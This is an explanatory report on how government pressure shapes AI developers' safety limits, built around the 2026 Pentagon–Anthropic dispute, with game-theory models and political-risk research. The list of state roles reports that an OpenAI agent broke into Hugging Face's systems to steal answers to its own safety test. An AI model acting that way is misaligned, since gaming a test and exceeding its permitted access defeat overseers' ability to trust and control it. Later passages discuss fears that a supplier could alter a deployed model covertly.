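# How political risk to AI developers affects whether they keep their safety limits

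## What safety lines and political risk are

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense told Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, to let the military use Claude for anything the law permits or be excluded from defense work as a danger to national security. To comply, Anthropic had to give up two limits on Claude's use, one on mass surveillance of Americans and the other on fully autonomous weapons.

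Those two limits are examples of safety lines, which are limits that a developer has set, publicly or in a contract, on the use, development or release of its models. The department wanted to replace them with an "any lawful use" term, a contract clause that lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, whatever the developer's own policy says. The dispute was therefore over legal uses that a developer refuses to support. Anthropic's chief executive argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that surveillance law has not kept up with AI. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI makes it possible to assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Tech Policy Press reported that Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, considered it the government's job, not the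 vendor's, to decide which military uses are lawful.

### Three kinds of safety line

A usage policy is the developer's published set of rules on what customers may do with its models. The developer can change it on its own. In its terms for business customers, Anthropic (2024) made the policy part of the contract and kept the right to update it. Developers can also make exceptions. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company tailor the restrictions for certain government customers if, in its own judgment, the remaining safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) allow case-by-case exceptions for approved partners, and they bar national security, police and intelligence work unless OpenAI has reviewed and approved it.

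Outsiders can read a usage policy and, with some effort, track changes to it. OpenAI keeps a dated changelog, but the entries are short. The one for 10 January 2024 records only that the company updated the policies "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance", so readers have to compare the two versions to find out which rules OpenAI removed. Exceptions are harder to track. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gives one example, foreign intelligence analysis by selected government bodies, but outsiders can't easily read the contracts themselves.

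Anthropic can warn, throttle, suspend or cut off a customer who breaks its rules, but a member of the public has no comparable way to hold Anthropic to a rule it wants to drop. The closest is the law on deception. According to Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards*, the Federal Trade Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission and California now treat companies' AI disclosures as representations they can enforce. This is a much bigger problem for a developer that ignores a rule still on its website than for one that rewrites the rule first.

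A contract restriction is a limit in an agreement with a particular customer, and changing it normally requires both sides to agree. Tillipman (2026), a specialist in government procurement, explains that how much it can restrain a government depends on how the agency buys, the type of contract and the terms. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) describes several ways of buying. An agency that orders through the General Services Administration's schedule, a set of pre-negotiated deals, gets the terms that office negotiated. If those include the vendor's usage policy, the agency generally cannot override it. When AI arrives as an upgrade to software the agency already licenses, the existing agreement applies. A fully negotiated procurement gives the agency the most room to write its own terms, but the procedure is burdensome.

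The public seldom sees the resulting contract terms. Even in the Pentagon dispute, which both sides conducted partly in the open, the full terms that each proposed remained unknown, as thezvi pointed out in *A Tale of Three Contracts*. The supplier can enforce a restriction by claiming breach or ending the contract, but only if it finds out about the breach, which may be difficult when the model runs on a classified network. The Pentagon objected to this power. Emil Michael, a senior official there, argued that restrictions in contracts from the Biden years threatened to paralyse missions in real time, and iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says* describes the fear that a provider could halt use at any moment. This is a serious worry for anyone planning an operation that depends on the model, and removing the restrictive clause does not end it.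 Tillipman notes that OpenAI's control over its cloud deployment and safety systems may constrain the military more in practice than the written limits Anthropic wanted.

A safety framework is a developer's document stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and when the developer would delay or stop. One such capability is the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as voluntary. The chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has an oversight role in the company. Anthropic commits to publishing each new version by the day it takes effect and logging the differences. As of late May, Anthropic's version history (2026) listed eight versions, four of them with a marked-up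 comparison with the previous text. The complete rewrite of February 2026 came with an explanatory post instead.

Frameworks are also the only one of these documents that a statute now requires some developers to follow. Since 1 January 2026, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of the law known as SB 53, has required large developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. A developer counts as large if it has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier-AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

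*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own risk practices and the state gets the power to check their claims. California law sets no substantive standard that a model must meet before release (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*), so a developer can lower its own bar and remain within the law if it publishes the new text and gives a reason. Loose wording in a framework also gives developers latitude. In February 2026 a watchdog, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic handles its SB 53 duties in compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so California cannot necessarily enforce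 a promise made in that policy, although the statute's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies.

A few commitments are binding in other ways. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions from OpenAI when it became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The campaigners at Not For Private Gain (2026) consider the most important concession to be the requirement that directors consider only the company's mission when making safety and security decisions.

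### Political risk

Political risk is the chance that government action or political hostility costs a company money, customers or freedom to operate. A state can impose that cost in several roles:

- **Customer.** The Pentagon is the federal government's biggest technology buyer, and its contract requirements can become de facto rules well beyond military systems, as Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) reported.
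- **Regulator.** Governments can write duties into law, and they may disagree about which. California requires safety frameworks; a task force at the US Justice Department is targeting California's AI laws, Moses reports.
- **Controller of exports.** A state can decide which chips and models leave the country, and for whom. Some developers welcome part of this: Amodei counts Anthropic among the advocates of strong controls on chips.
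- **Investigator.** In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to its own safety test. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote to the company on behalf of several states. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the coalition believes OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws.
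- **Public critic.** An official can hurt a company's standing without using any legal power, as Hegseth could when he attacked "ideological constraints" in commercial AI.

Political risk can lead a developer to tighten or loosen its safety lines. For example, the attorneys general wanted more caution from OpenAI, while the Pentagon wanted fewer limits from Anthropic.

Losing a contract after refusing its terms is an ordinary commercial outcome, and Amodei accepted that the department may pick its suppliers. Retaliation is a penalty that a government imposes on a company for refusing a demand or criticising the government, and it reaches beyond the disputed deal. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with a supply-chain-risk designation, a US government finding that a supplier endangers national security. The designation excludes the supplier's products from covered government systems. The New York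 Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) explains that neither the Pentagon nor its contractors may then use the supplier's technology in their government work. Hegseth implied more broadly that anyone doing business with the military would have to stop doing business with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) disputed that he had the authority. A contractor deciding whether to keep using Claude would have had to guess which reading would prevail, and that doubt alone can drive customers away.

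The effect of a refusal depends partly on substitution, which is when a rival supplies what another company has refused to. If a rival has a model of similar quality ready, the company that refuses loses the revenue, and the government may still be able to use AI for the refused purpose.

### What can happen to a line

Suppose a developer's usage policy bars police from using its model for facial recognition, and an interior ministry wants the ban removed. This example and its outcomes below are hypothetical.

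| Outcome | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Held | The developer refuses, loses the ministry's business and goes on applying the ban. |
| Narrowed | It rewrites the ban to cover only live cameras in public places. Police may now search stored photographs. |
| Waived for one customer | It signs a contract that exempts the ministry's border force. The ban still applies to every other force. |
| Reinterpreted | It leaves the wording alone but decides that matching a face against a list of ten suspects is "verification" and falls outside the ban. |
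| Dropped openly | It deletes the ban and publishes a post explaining why. |
| Dropped without announcement | It leaves the ban out of the next version and logs the edit as "improved clarity". |

A developer can waive a ban in a confidential contract, or reinterpret it in a lawyer's memo, without changing its public policy page. The page then looks the same as if the developer had kept the ban, so anyone relying on policy pages will tend to overestimate how many safety limits developers have kept.

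### Why a line changed

Even when a change is visible, its cause may be unclear. The developer may have yielded to a government, feared losing ground to rivals, responded to ordinary customer complaints, or changed its mind about the danger. Anthropic cited the behaviour of other developers when it rewrote its framework in 2026, a revised view of the risk when it relaxed a threshold in 2024, and feedback from users when it loosened its rules on political content. Such statements are weak evidence, because a company has little to gain from announcing that it gave in to a government, and one that wants sympathy may blame pressure for a change it wanted anyway.

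Timing is most useful for ruling causes out. A change that came before a demand cannot be a response to it, though it may anticipate it. Two events on the same day may be unrelated. Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite of its framework on 24 February 2026, the same day that Hegseth met Amodei and set a deadline for the end of that week. That does not show that the meeting prompted the rewrite, because the framework deals with catastrophic risks, leaves other concerns to the usage policy, and would take more than a day to rewrite. The dates do not rule out political influence either, because the contract talks had been going on for months. When a policy is announced before it takes effect, the announcement is the date to compare, since an event that fell between the two dates did not prompt the change. OpenAI logged its latest policy change on 21 October 2026 and put it into effect on 20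 November; Anthropic announced one on 8 October for 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

Documents deserve more weight when the people who wrote them could face consequences for getting them wrong. Examples are court filings and the S-1, which a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public and which lists the risks the company sees. Changelogs and marked-up versions are good evidence of what changed but seldom of why. The justifications that SB 53 requires will add to the record, but the drawback is that the developer writes them.

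Comparing a developer with its rivals gives a rough indication of why it loosened a safety rule. Competition or customer demand is the more likely reason if developers with no government business loosened the same rule in the same months, while political pressure is more likely if only those bidding for a ministry's contract did. The comparison is always imperfect because companies watch one another, and a penalty on one may lead others to change their rules without anyone demanding it.

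Who gained from a change can also help explain why it was made. If a change allows only the use an official asked for, that suggests the official influenced it. Anthropic's looser rules on political content, however, helped people doing policy research and civic education, which fits the reason Anthropic gave. Often the gains are too widely spread to identify the motive. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training, though it had declined to support the bill before the governor signed it (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). The request might help to prevent a catastrophe. It might also hinder competitors, one expert told Fortune (2026), and it could reassure regulators and investors after the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI stood to gain in each of these ways, so we can't infer its motive from what it gained.

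## What a company weighs when a government demands a concession

Suppose a government tells an AI developer to drop one of its safety lines or lose a contract, and hints that worse may follow. In a simple model, the company compares the expected cost of refusing with the cost of giving in, and holds its line if

C + qL < R + F

C is the value of the contract the company would lose by refusing. L is the loss from a wider penalty, such as a ban on dealing with other customers, and q is the chance that the penalty sticks. R is what the company would lose in staff, customers and reputation by conceding, and F is the loss from later demands that conceding would invite. C should be lost profit rather than revenue, so a contract's face value overstates it.

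### An illustrative calculation

The figures here are illustrative. A company worth $380 billion stands to lose a contract worth $0.2 billion. A wider penalty would destroy 10% of the company's value, so L is $38 billion. Conceding would cost it $5 billion, counting R and F together. If the contract were all it could lose, it would refuse, because $0.2 billion is far less than $5 billion. With the wider penalty in play, the two sides balance when

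q = (5 − 0.2) / 38 ≈ 0.126

The company therefore concedes if it thinks the chance that the penalty will stand is above about 12.6%. The table shows how this threshold changes when one figure varies and the others stay the same.

| Change | Company gives way when q exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6% |
| Contract worth nothing | 13.2% |
| Contract worth $1 billion | 10.5% |
| Penalty destroys 5% of the company's value | 25.3% |
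| Penalty destroys 20% of the company's value | 6.3% |
| Conceding costs $10 billion | 25.8% |

Making the contract five times as large moves the tipping point by about two percentage points, while doubling the penalty halves the tipping point. A government that wants a concession gets most of its leverage from a believable threat to the rest of the company's business and very little from the contract.

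The prospect of a court blocking the penalty can lower q enough for the company to refuse, even before a judge rules. If the company puts q at 30%, refusing costs it $11.6 billion on average, and it concedes. If its lawyers then persuade it that a judge will probably block the penalty, and q falls to 5%, refusing costs $2.1 billion on average, and it refuses. But litigation takes time, and customers worried about the outcome may leave in the meantime. Suppose the company permanently loses 5% of L, or $1.9 billion, before any ruling. The tipping point for q then drops from 12.6% to about 8%, even if the company is sure to get a fair hearing.

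R depends on who finds out about the concession. If R is $3 billion of the $5 billion, and a confidential waiver would halve R, the tipping point for a secret concession is about 8.7%. A company that would resist a public change to its usage policy might therefore agree to the same change in a private contract.

F is the hardest term to estimate. Giving in shows the government that threats work, but refusing may also bring further demands, so F should include only the difference between the two. F also depends on what the company concedes. If it accepts an "any lawful use" term, the government has little more to ask for on permitted uses, and later demands would have to concern something else, such as the model's technical safeguards.

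The model gives the same result whether a demand is reasonable or abusive. A defense ministry might threaten to exclude a supplier out of revenge or out of a real worry about being cut off, and the company would yield at the same q either way. The model also covers demands for tighter limits. In that case R may be small or even negative, since staff and the public may welcome the change, but the company would have to count the sales it loses by delaying or restricting an AI model.

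### When a rival faces the same demand

A government is more likely to penalize a company for refusing a demand if it can get the same service from a competitor. In the Pentagon dispute, OpenAI signed a deal hours after the threat against Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk*. Each company therefore has to consider whether its competitors will accept the government's terms.

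Suppose companies A and B receive the same demand, and each must answer without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs are invented, and A's is listed first.

| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 0, 0 | −4, +2 |
| **A accepts** | +2, −4 | −1, −1 |

If B refuses, A gets 2 by accepting and 0 by refusing. If B accepts, A gets −1 by accepting and −4 by refusing. A does better by accepting either way, and so does B. Both therefore accept and get −1, although both would have got 0 by refusing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to refuse would not be enough to change the outcome, since each company would gain by breaking it.

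Now suppose that accepting costs each company 2.5 more, perhaps because engineers resign from any developer that accepts.

| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 0, 0 | −4, −0.5 |
| **A accepts** | −0.5, −4 | −3.5, −3.5 |

Joint refusal is now stable, because a company that expects its rival to refuse gets 0 by refusing and −0.5 by accepting. Joint acceptance is also stable, because a company that expects its rival to accept gets −3.5 by accepting and −4 by refusing. Both outcomes are stable when the extra cost is between 2 and 3. Below 2, each company accepts regardless of what the other does, and above 3, each refuses regardless.

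At 2.5, each company's decision depends on what it expects the other to do. A refuses only if it thinks B is more likely than not to refuse, so two companies with the same principles and costs could both accept only because neither trusted the other to refuse.

An early, public refusal therefore gives the rival a gain of 2 in the original game, but in the altered game the rival's best response is to refuse as well. A public refusal might even help create the altered game if it stirs up engineers at the rival company. Axios reported that defense officials suspected Amodei of trying to do that with his public statement, and feared that it could harm their future dealings with AI companies.

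A government can respond by penalizing refusal. In the altered game, a penalty of just over 0.5 on each company that refuses makes accepting the better choice again, whatever the rival does. This may be defensible from the government's side, because if both companies refused, an elected government could not buy a lawful service from either.

Some evidence suggests that companies with few rivals reason this way. In *Where Are the Multinationals Headed?*, Vernon (1993) thought that American companies in concentrated industries tended to follow one another into the same foreign countries because following often seemed safer. A company that stayed at home would let a successful leader grow stronger unopposed, while one that followed a mistaken leader would suffer from the same mistake as its rival. Vernon drew this from individual cases and allowed for other explanations, such as both companies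 responding to the same outside event. His argument doesn't test how AI developers behave, but by analogy it explains why a developer might accept terms that it suspects are a mistake.

### The obsolescing bargain

The later demands in F depend on how bargaining power shifts after a company commits itself. Vernon described one such shift in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay* and named it the "obsolescing bargain". Eden and Molot (2002), in *Insiders, outsiders and host country bargains*, note that he assumed the company was foreign and was entering a developing country to extract its natural resources.

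A foreign mining company can at first invest elsewhere and has skills that the country lacks, so the government offers it good terms. Once the company has built the mine, it cannot move it, and *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes how its assets become hostages. If profits are higher than anyone expected and flow abroad, the original terms start to look too generous. Local firms may also learn enough to replace the foreign one. *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000) quotes Vernon's version of the host government's question, "What have you done for me lately?" The government then asks for more, from higher taxes up to the whole mine.

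A hypothetical mine costs $1 billion to build and then earns $200 million a year above running costs for ten years. Ignoring interest, the company will build it only if it can keep at least $100 million a year. Once the mine is built, the company cannot recover the construction money, so it will keep operating even if the government takes $190 million a year, because $10 million is better than nothing. The government therefore has the least to gain from keeping a promise of low tax after the company has relied on that promise to build the mine.

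The theory fitted the nationalisations of the early 1970s, but even then companies could protect themselves. Chile nationalised two American copper companies in 1971. Kennecott, which had built alliances inside and outside the country, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, got none. Eden and colleagues also recount how oil companies defeated Canada's National Energy Program by enlisting the US government, moving their rigs out of the country and cancelling investments.

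The pattern is weaker outside natural resources. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, studied 563 subsidiaries of manufacturers in 49 countries. He found that bargaining power affected the terms, but that manufacturers did not steadily lose it as mining and oil companies did. Where technology kept changing, the bargain would become obsolete very slowly, and companies might even gain power. Mexico's bargaining position with foreign carmakers was strongest before they entered, and the carmakers grew stronger once they had close ties with local suppliers and dealers. Sauvant and Wells (2021), in *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain*, argue that even in natural resources, international investment agreements now protect investors from renegotiation, so governments have to get the first contract right.

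An AI developer resembles the mining company in one respect. It may have built data centres, hired thousands of people and found most of its customers in one country, and it cannot easily move them when the government's demands grow. The comparison fails in several others:

- **The government is often the developer's own.** A treaty that protects foreign investors does not help an American company against the Pentagon, and the company has no foreign home government to enlist, as the oil companies in Canada did. Eden does find in Vernon's last book, published in 1998, a concern that home governments were also starting to demand more.
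- **The asset loses value quickly.** A seized copper mine still produces copper. A seized model falls behind newer ones within months, and the government would need the developer's staff to build its successor. This puts AI closer to the industries with changing technology that Kobrin described.
- **The customer can become dependent too.** Once an agency has built a model into its daily work, replacing it takes time and money. The developer's position may then strengthen, as the carmakers' did in Mexico, and the Pentagon's complaints about restrictive contracts reflected a fear of that dependence.
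- **Replacements already exist.** In Vernon's account, local competitors emerge gradually. A leading AI developer may face a rival with a comparable model on the day the government makes its demand.
- **The dispute is over use.** A mining company and a government can split profits in any proportion. They can also compromise on a ban on surveillance, by narrowing it, but staff may regard any exception as a defeat.

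Eden and Molot offer a version that fits AI better, in which a government bargains with established companies and newcomers at the same time. They study Canada's car industry, where Honda, Toyota and Hyundai arrived in the 1980s to challenge Ford, General Motors and Chrysler. Each side's power depends on how much the other wants what it has and what alternatives the other has. By that standard, a developer is strongest when it has the only model that can do what the government needs, an advantage it could lose when a rival releases its next model.

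### Measuring the risk company by company

The model assumes that political trouble can affect one company without affecting its competitors. Hassan, Hollander and colleagues (2019), in *Firm-Level Political Risk*, found a way to check whether this generally happens. They measured how much of each company's earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with analysts, dealt with political risk. They used transcripts of 178,173 calls from 7,357 companies listed in the United States between 2002 and 2016.

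To identify political language, they compared a textbook on American politics and newspaper articles on domestic politics with an accounting textbook, business news and recordings of ordinary speech. They kept the two-word phrases that appeared only in the political texts, such as "the constitution" and "public opinion". For each call, they counted how often these phrases came within ten words of "risk", "uncertainty" or a synonym, giving more weight to phrases that were common in the political texts. They then divided this weighted count by the total number of two-word phrases in the call to get the score.

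Hassan and colleagues read the 20 highest-scoring transcripts and found that 19 contained substantial discussion of political risk. The top one came from a casino company facing a ballot initiative on betting limits and a possible smoking ban. Scores rose around federal elections, and the average across companies had a correlation of 0.82 with a newspaper-based index of uncertainty about economic policy.

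Companies with higher scores behaved more cautiously. An increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary, went with these changes:

| Outcome | Associated change |
|---|---|
| Capital investment rate | 0.16 percentage points lower |
| Growth in planned capital spending | 0.34 percentage points lower |
| Employment growth | 0.77 percentage points lower |
| Donations to politicians | 8.7% higher |
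| Lobbying expenditure | about 19% higher |

The fall in employment growth is large, at 11.5% of the average rate, but the fall in the investment rate is only 1.4% of its average. Donations rose mainly among larger companies, which have more to gain from swaying a decision. When a company's political risk on a topic such as health care rose by one standard deviation, the company became 11% more likely, relative to the average, to lobby on that topic in the next quarter.

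The most relevant result is that 91.69% of the variation in risk scores was specific to individual companies. A rule on mercury from coal furnaces, for instance, may affect only a handful of power companies. Changes affecting a whole sector accounted for 7.50% of the variation, and changes affecting the whole economy for 0.81%. Hassan and colleagues acknowledge that measurement error probably inflates the company-level share, but the scores were still linked to hiring, investment and lobbying when they compared companies within the same sector and period. This supports the game's assumption that a company that refuses can suffer while its rival gains.

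The study does not claim that political risk caused these changes. Managers could also be blaming politicians for bad results, although controlling for the tone of the call and recent performance made little difference. The scores measure the risk that managers and analysts perceive, which suits a model of decisions but may differ from the actual risk. The study did not measure whether companies gave in to government demands, so it cannot provide a value for q or the tipping point. It does suggest that a company can spend money on changing the government's mind, an option the inequality leaves out.

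### What the model leaves out

Founders may have convictions that they will not trade. If a chief executive regards a limit as a moral one, R is in effect infinite and no threat will work. Conviction can also favour the government, because a founder who believes that the armed forces should have the best available models may drop a restriction without any pressure. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether a company refused out of principle or self-interest, since a principled refusal also pleases staff. Pride also motivates both sides. Axios described the Pentagon dispute as having become "as much about ego as AI".

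The company also has to act before it knows what the threat means. If its estimates of q range from 5% to 30%, the expected cost of refusing in the earlier example ranges from $2.1 billion to $11.6 billion, and the $5 billion cost of conceding falls within that range. L may be even less certain. On the broadest reading of Hegseth's threat, Nvidia would have had to stop selling Anthropic the chips it needs to survive. If the penalty wiped out the company's entire $380 billion value, the tipping point would fall to about 1.3%. A vague threat can be more effective than a precise one because the company has to allow for the worst reading.

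Finally, people within the company and within the government may disagree. Suppose the finance chief thinks conceding would cost $2 billion, while the head of research, who expects resignations, thinks it would cost $12 billion. Their tipping points are 4.7% and 31%, so they will disagree at any q in between, and the outcome depends on who has the authority to decide. In government, one agency may want to keep using a model that another wants to ban. This disagreement can help the company by making a penalty less likely to remain in force. It can also make conceding less attractive, because the official who offers a settlement may be unable to stop another part of the government from making the next demand.

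## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms and what followed

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 and accepted Anthropic's limits on it for well over a year. From March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, under a looser usage policy than the one for businesses. Anthropic allowed the department to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and run offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin listed these facts as undisputed in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not technically enforce the two prohibitions or see how the department used Claude, so it relied on the contract.

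The department expanded its dealings with Anthropic despite both prohibitions. After 18 months of vetting, it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025, its AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In August, the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, agreed with Anthropic to offer Claude Gov to all three branches.

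### From contract to ultimatum

The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let it and its contractors and subcontractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two. From early December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Lin described their exchanges as respectful throughout, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

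On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand a general rule in a memo on AI strategy. Under a heading that included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism", he directed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. Exempting Anthropic would now have meant departing from department policy, which presumably left Michael less room to settle.

US forces' capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January added to the distrust. Press reports claimed that Anthropic had raised concerns about Claude's part in the operation with Palantir, a defense software company. Michael later cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about a sensitive operation as a reason to doubt the company. The government never showed whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the legality of the operation or something else. Before the department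 took any action, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude.

Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

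These two views of Claude are hard to reconcile, since a government would not normally force a company to provide a product that endangers national security. The threats make more sense as bargaining tactics than as assessments of risk, and Lin later counted them as evidence that the department did not really fear sabotage.

Amodei refused the department's terms in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

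### The orders and the designation

President Trump responded on social media the next afternoon by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours.

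Agencies that weren't involved in the dispute complied almost immediately. The federal personnel office blocked Claude, the housing finance regulator stopped using it entirely, and the Treasury followed on Monday. Someone at the State Department told colleagues to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

The department produced its justification after the announcement, in a four-page risk memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, the next business day. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here". On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems, and extended the ban to contractors' defense work.

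Contractors had to work out for themselves what the penalty covered. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, reported that Lockheed Martin would follow the president's direction and look for other language models, while Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense. Microsoft's reading matched Amodei's description of the formal notice. Lockheed's caution suggests that the threat on X also influenced companies, even though Hegseth had no legal power to carry it out.

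### What the Pentagon feared

The department's public position was that a vendor must not "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses of a critical tool. In support, Michael described a negotiating meeting on 4 December at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession that made the limits more flexible, but a commander could reasonably hear it as a requirement to ask a software company for permission in the middle of a battle.

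Michael also argued that the department could not depend on a model that its supplier could change. In his memo he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Anthropic answered with sworn evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before they use it.

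The government offered no evidence to the contrary and moved to a narrower claim, that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral and policy judgments into the next version. This claim is harder to dismiss, because nobody can fully inspect what a model has learned, testers may miss a rare behaviour, and a military that wants to keep up with its rivals will need new versions. But these problems apply to every AI supplier, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Its case relied on a loss of trust in Anthropic in particular.

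Anthropic's openness about its limits can support either side. A supplier that announces which tasks it will not support gives its customer a specific reason to expect refusals. But a saboteur would not tell the customer in advance which tasks it would refuse.

The Pentagon denied wanting either of the prohibited uses. In February its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, the radio station WFMD reported. If that was true, the exceptions would have restricted the department little in practice, and it was defending a principle about who sets the rules. Parnell's assurance on surveillance also did not address Anthropic's main worry. Amodei was concerned about lawful surveillance, such as combining records that agencies can already buy, and the department could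 disclaim illegal surveillance while keeping that option.

### Why Anthropic held to its two exceptions

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mostly technical. It said its training and testing showed that Claude could not yet operate them reliably, and that a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. Because the objection was about current models, the company might drop it as models improve.

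Anthropic objected to surveillance on both technical and moral grounds. Amodei had argued that surveillance law is out of date, and he also warned in the emails that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. In its public statement on 27 February, after Hegseth's announcement, Anthropic called mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. It also said that, to its knowledge, the two exceptions had not affected any government mission.

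Anthropic had more expertise behind one objection than the other. Manufacturers routinely tell customers what a product cannot safely do, and Anthropic knows more about Claude's failures than the Pentagon does. But it doesn't know better than the Pentagon whether Congress allows too much surveillance. On that question, it was acting as a citizen with a strong view, though it also had a product the government wanted.

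### Who should decide lawful military use

Supporters of the government argue that decisions about the use of force belong to people whom voters can remove. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority and operational control belong to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objected to the operational uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a mission-critical system reserves control over its lawful uses.

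This argument has merit whatever one thinks of the two limits. Congress can tighten surveillance law, and a president who abuses it can lose office, but the public can't vote on Anthropic's usage policy. If every supplier set its own conditions, what the armed forces could do would depend on differing private rules that companies can rewrite. People who like Anthropic's limits might object if another supplier refused to let its software help defend an ally.

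Anthropic replied that it had never asked to make military decisions. Amodei said the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". A company that declines to supply a tool for some use does not forbid the government that use, because the government can buy from someone else or build its own. The law also limits what officials may do, but it does not oblige every company to help them do everything it allows. When Congress has wanted to compel supply, it has passed laws such as the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth raised as an option before choosing the designation.

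The reply is strongest before a government depends on a product. By February 2026, Claude was already embedded in classified systems, the department had given itself six months to remove it, and the United States was about to go to war with Iran. A government that easily accepts a limit during procurement may see it as a veto once replacing the supplier would take half a year. However, the limits had been in the contract from the start, and the department knew about them when it chose to build on Claude.

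The democratic argument also does not justify everything the government did. It gives the Pentagon good reason to insist on its terms and to buy elsewhere if a supplier refuses, which Anthropic never contested. It does not explain why the housing finance regulator should stop using Claude, or why an aircraft manufacturer should not use it to write marketing copy. A group of former defense and national security officials, including the former CIA director Michael Hayden, told lawmakers that using a tool meant for foreign adversaries against an American company was a "category error".

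### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, which differ in whom they cover, what conduct counts and which court reviews the decision. Congress passed the first, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010, when it feared that a globalised technology industry had left the Pentagon open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements". The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which other agencies can also use. The D.C. Circuit quoted its main provisions in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

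| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 2018 Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
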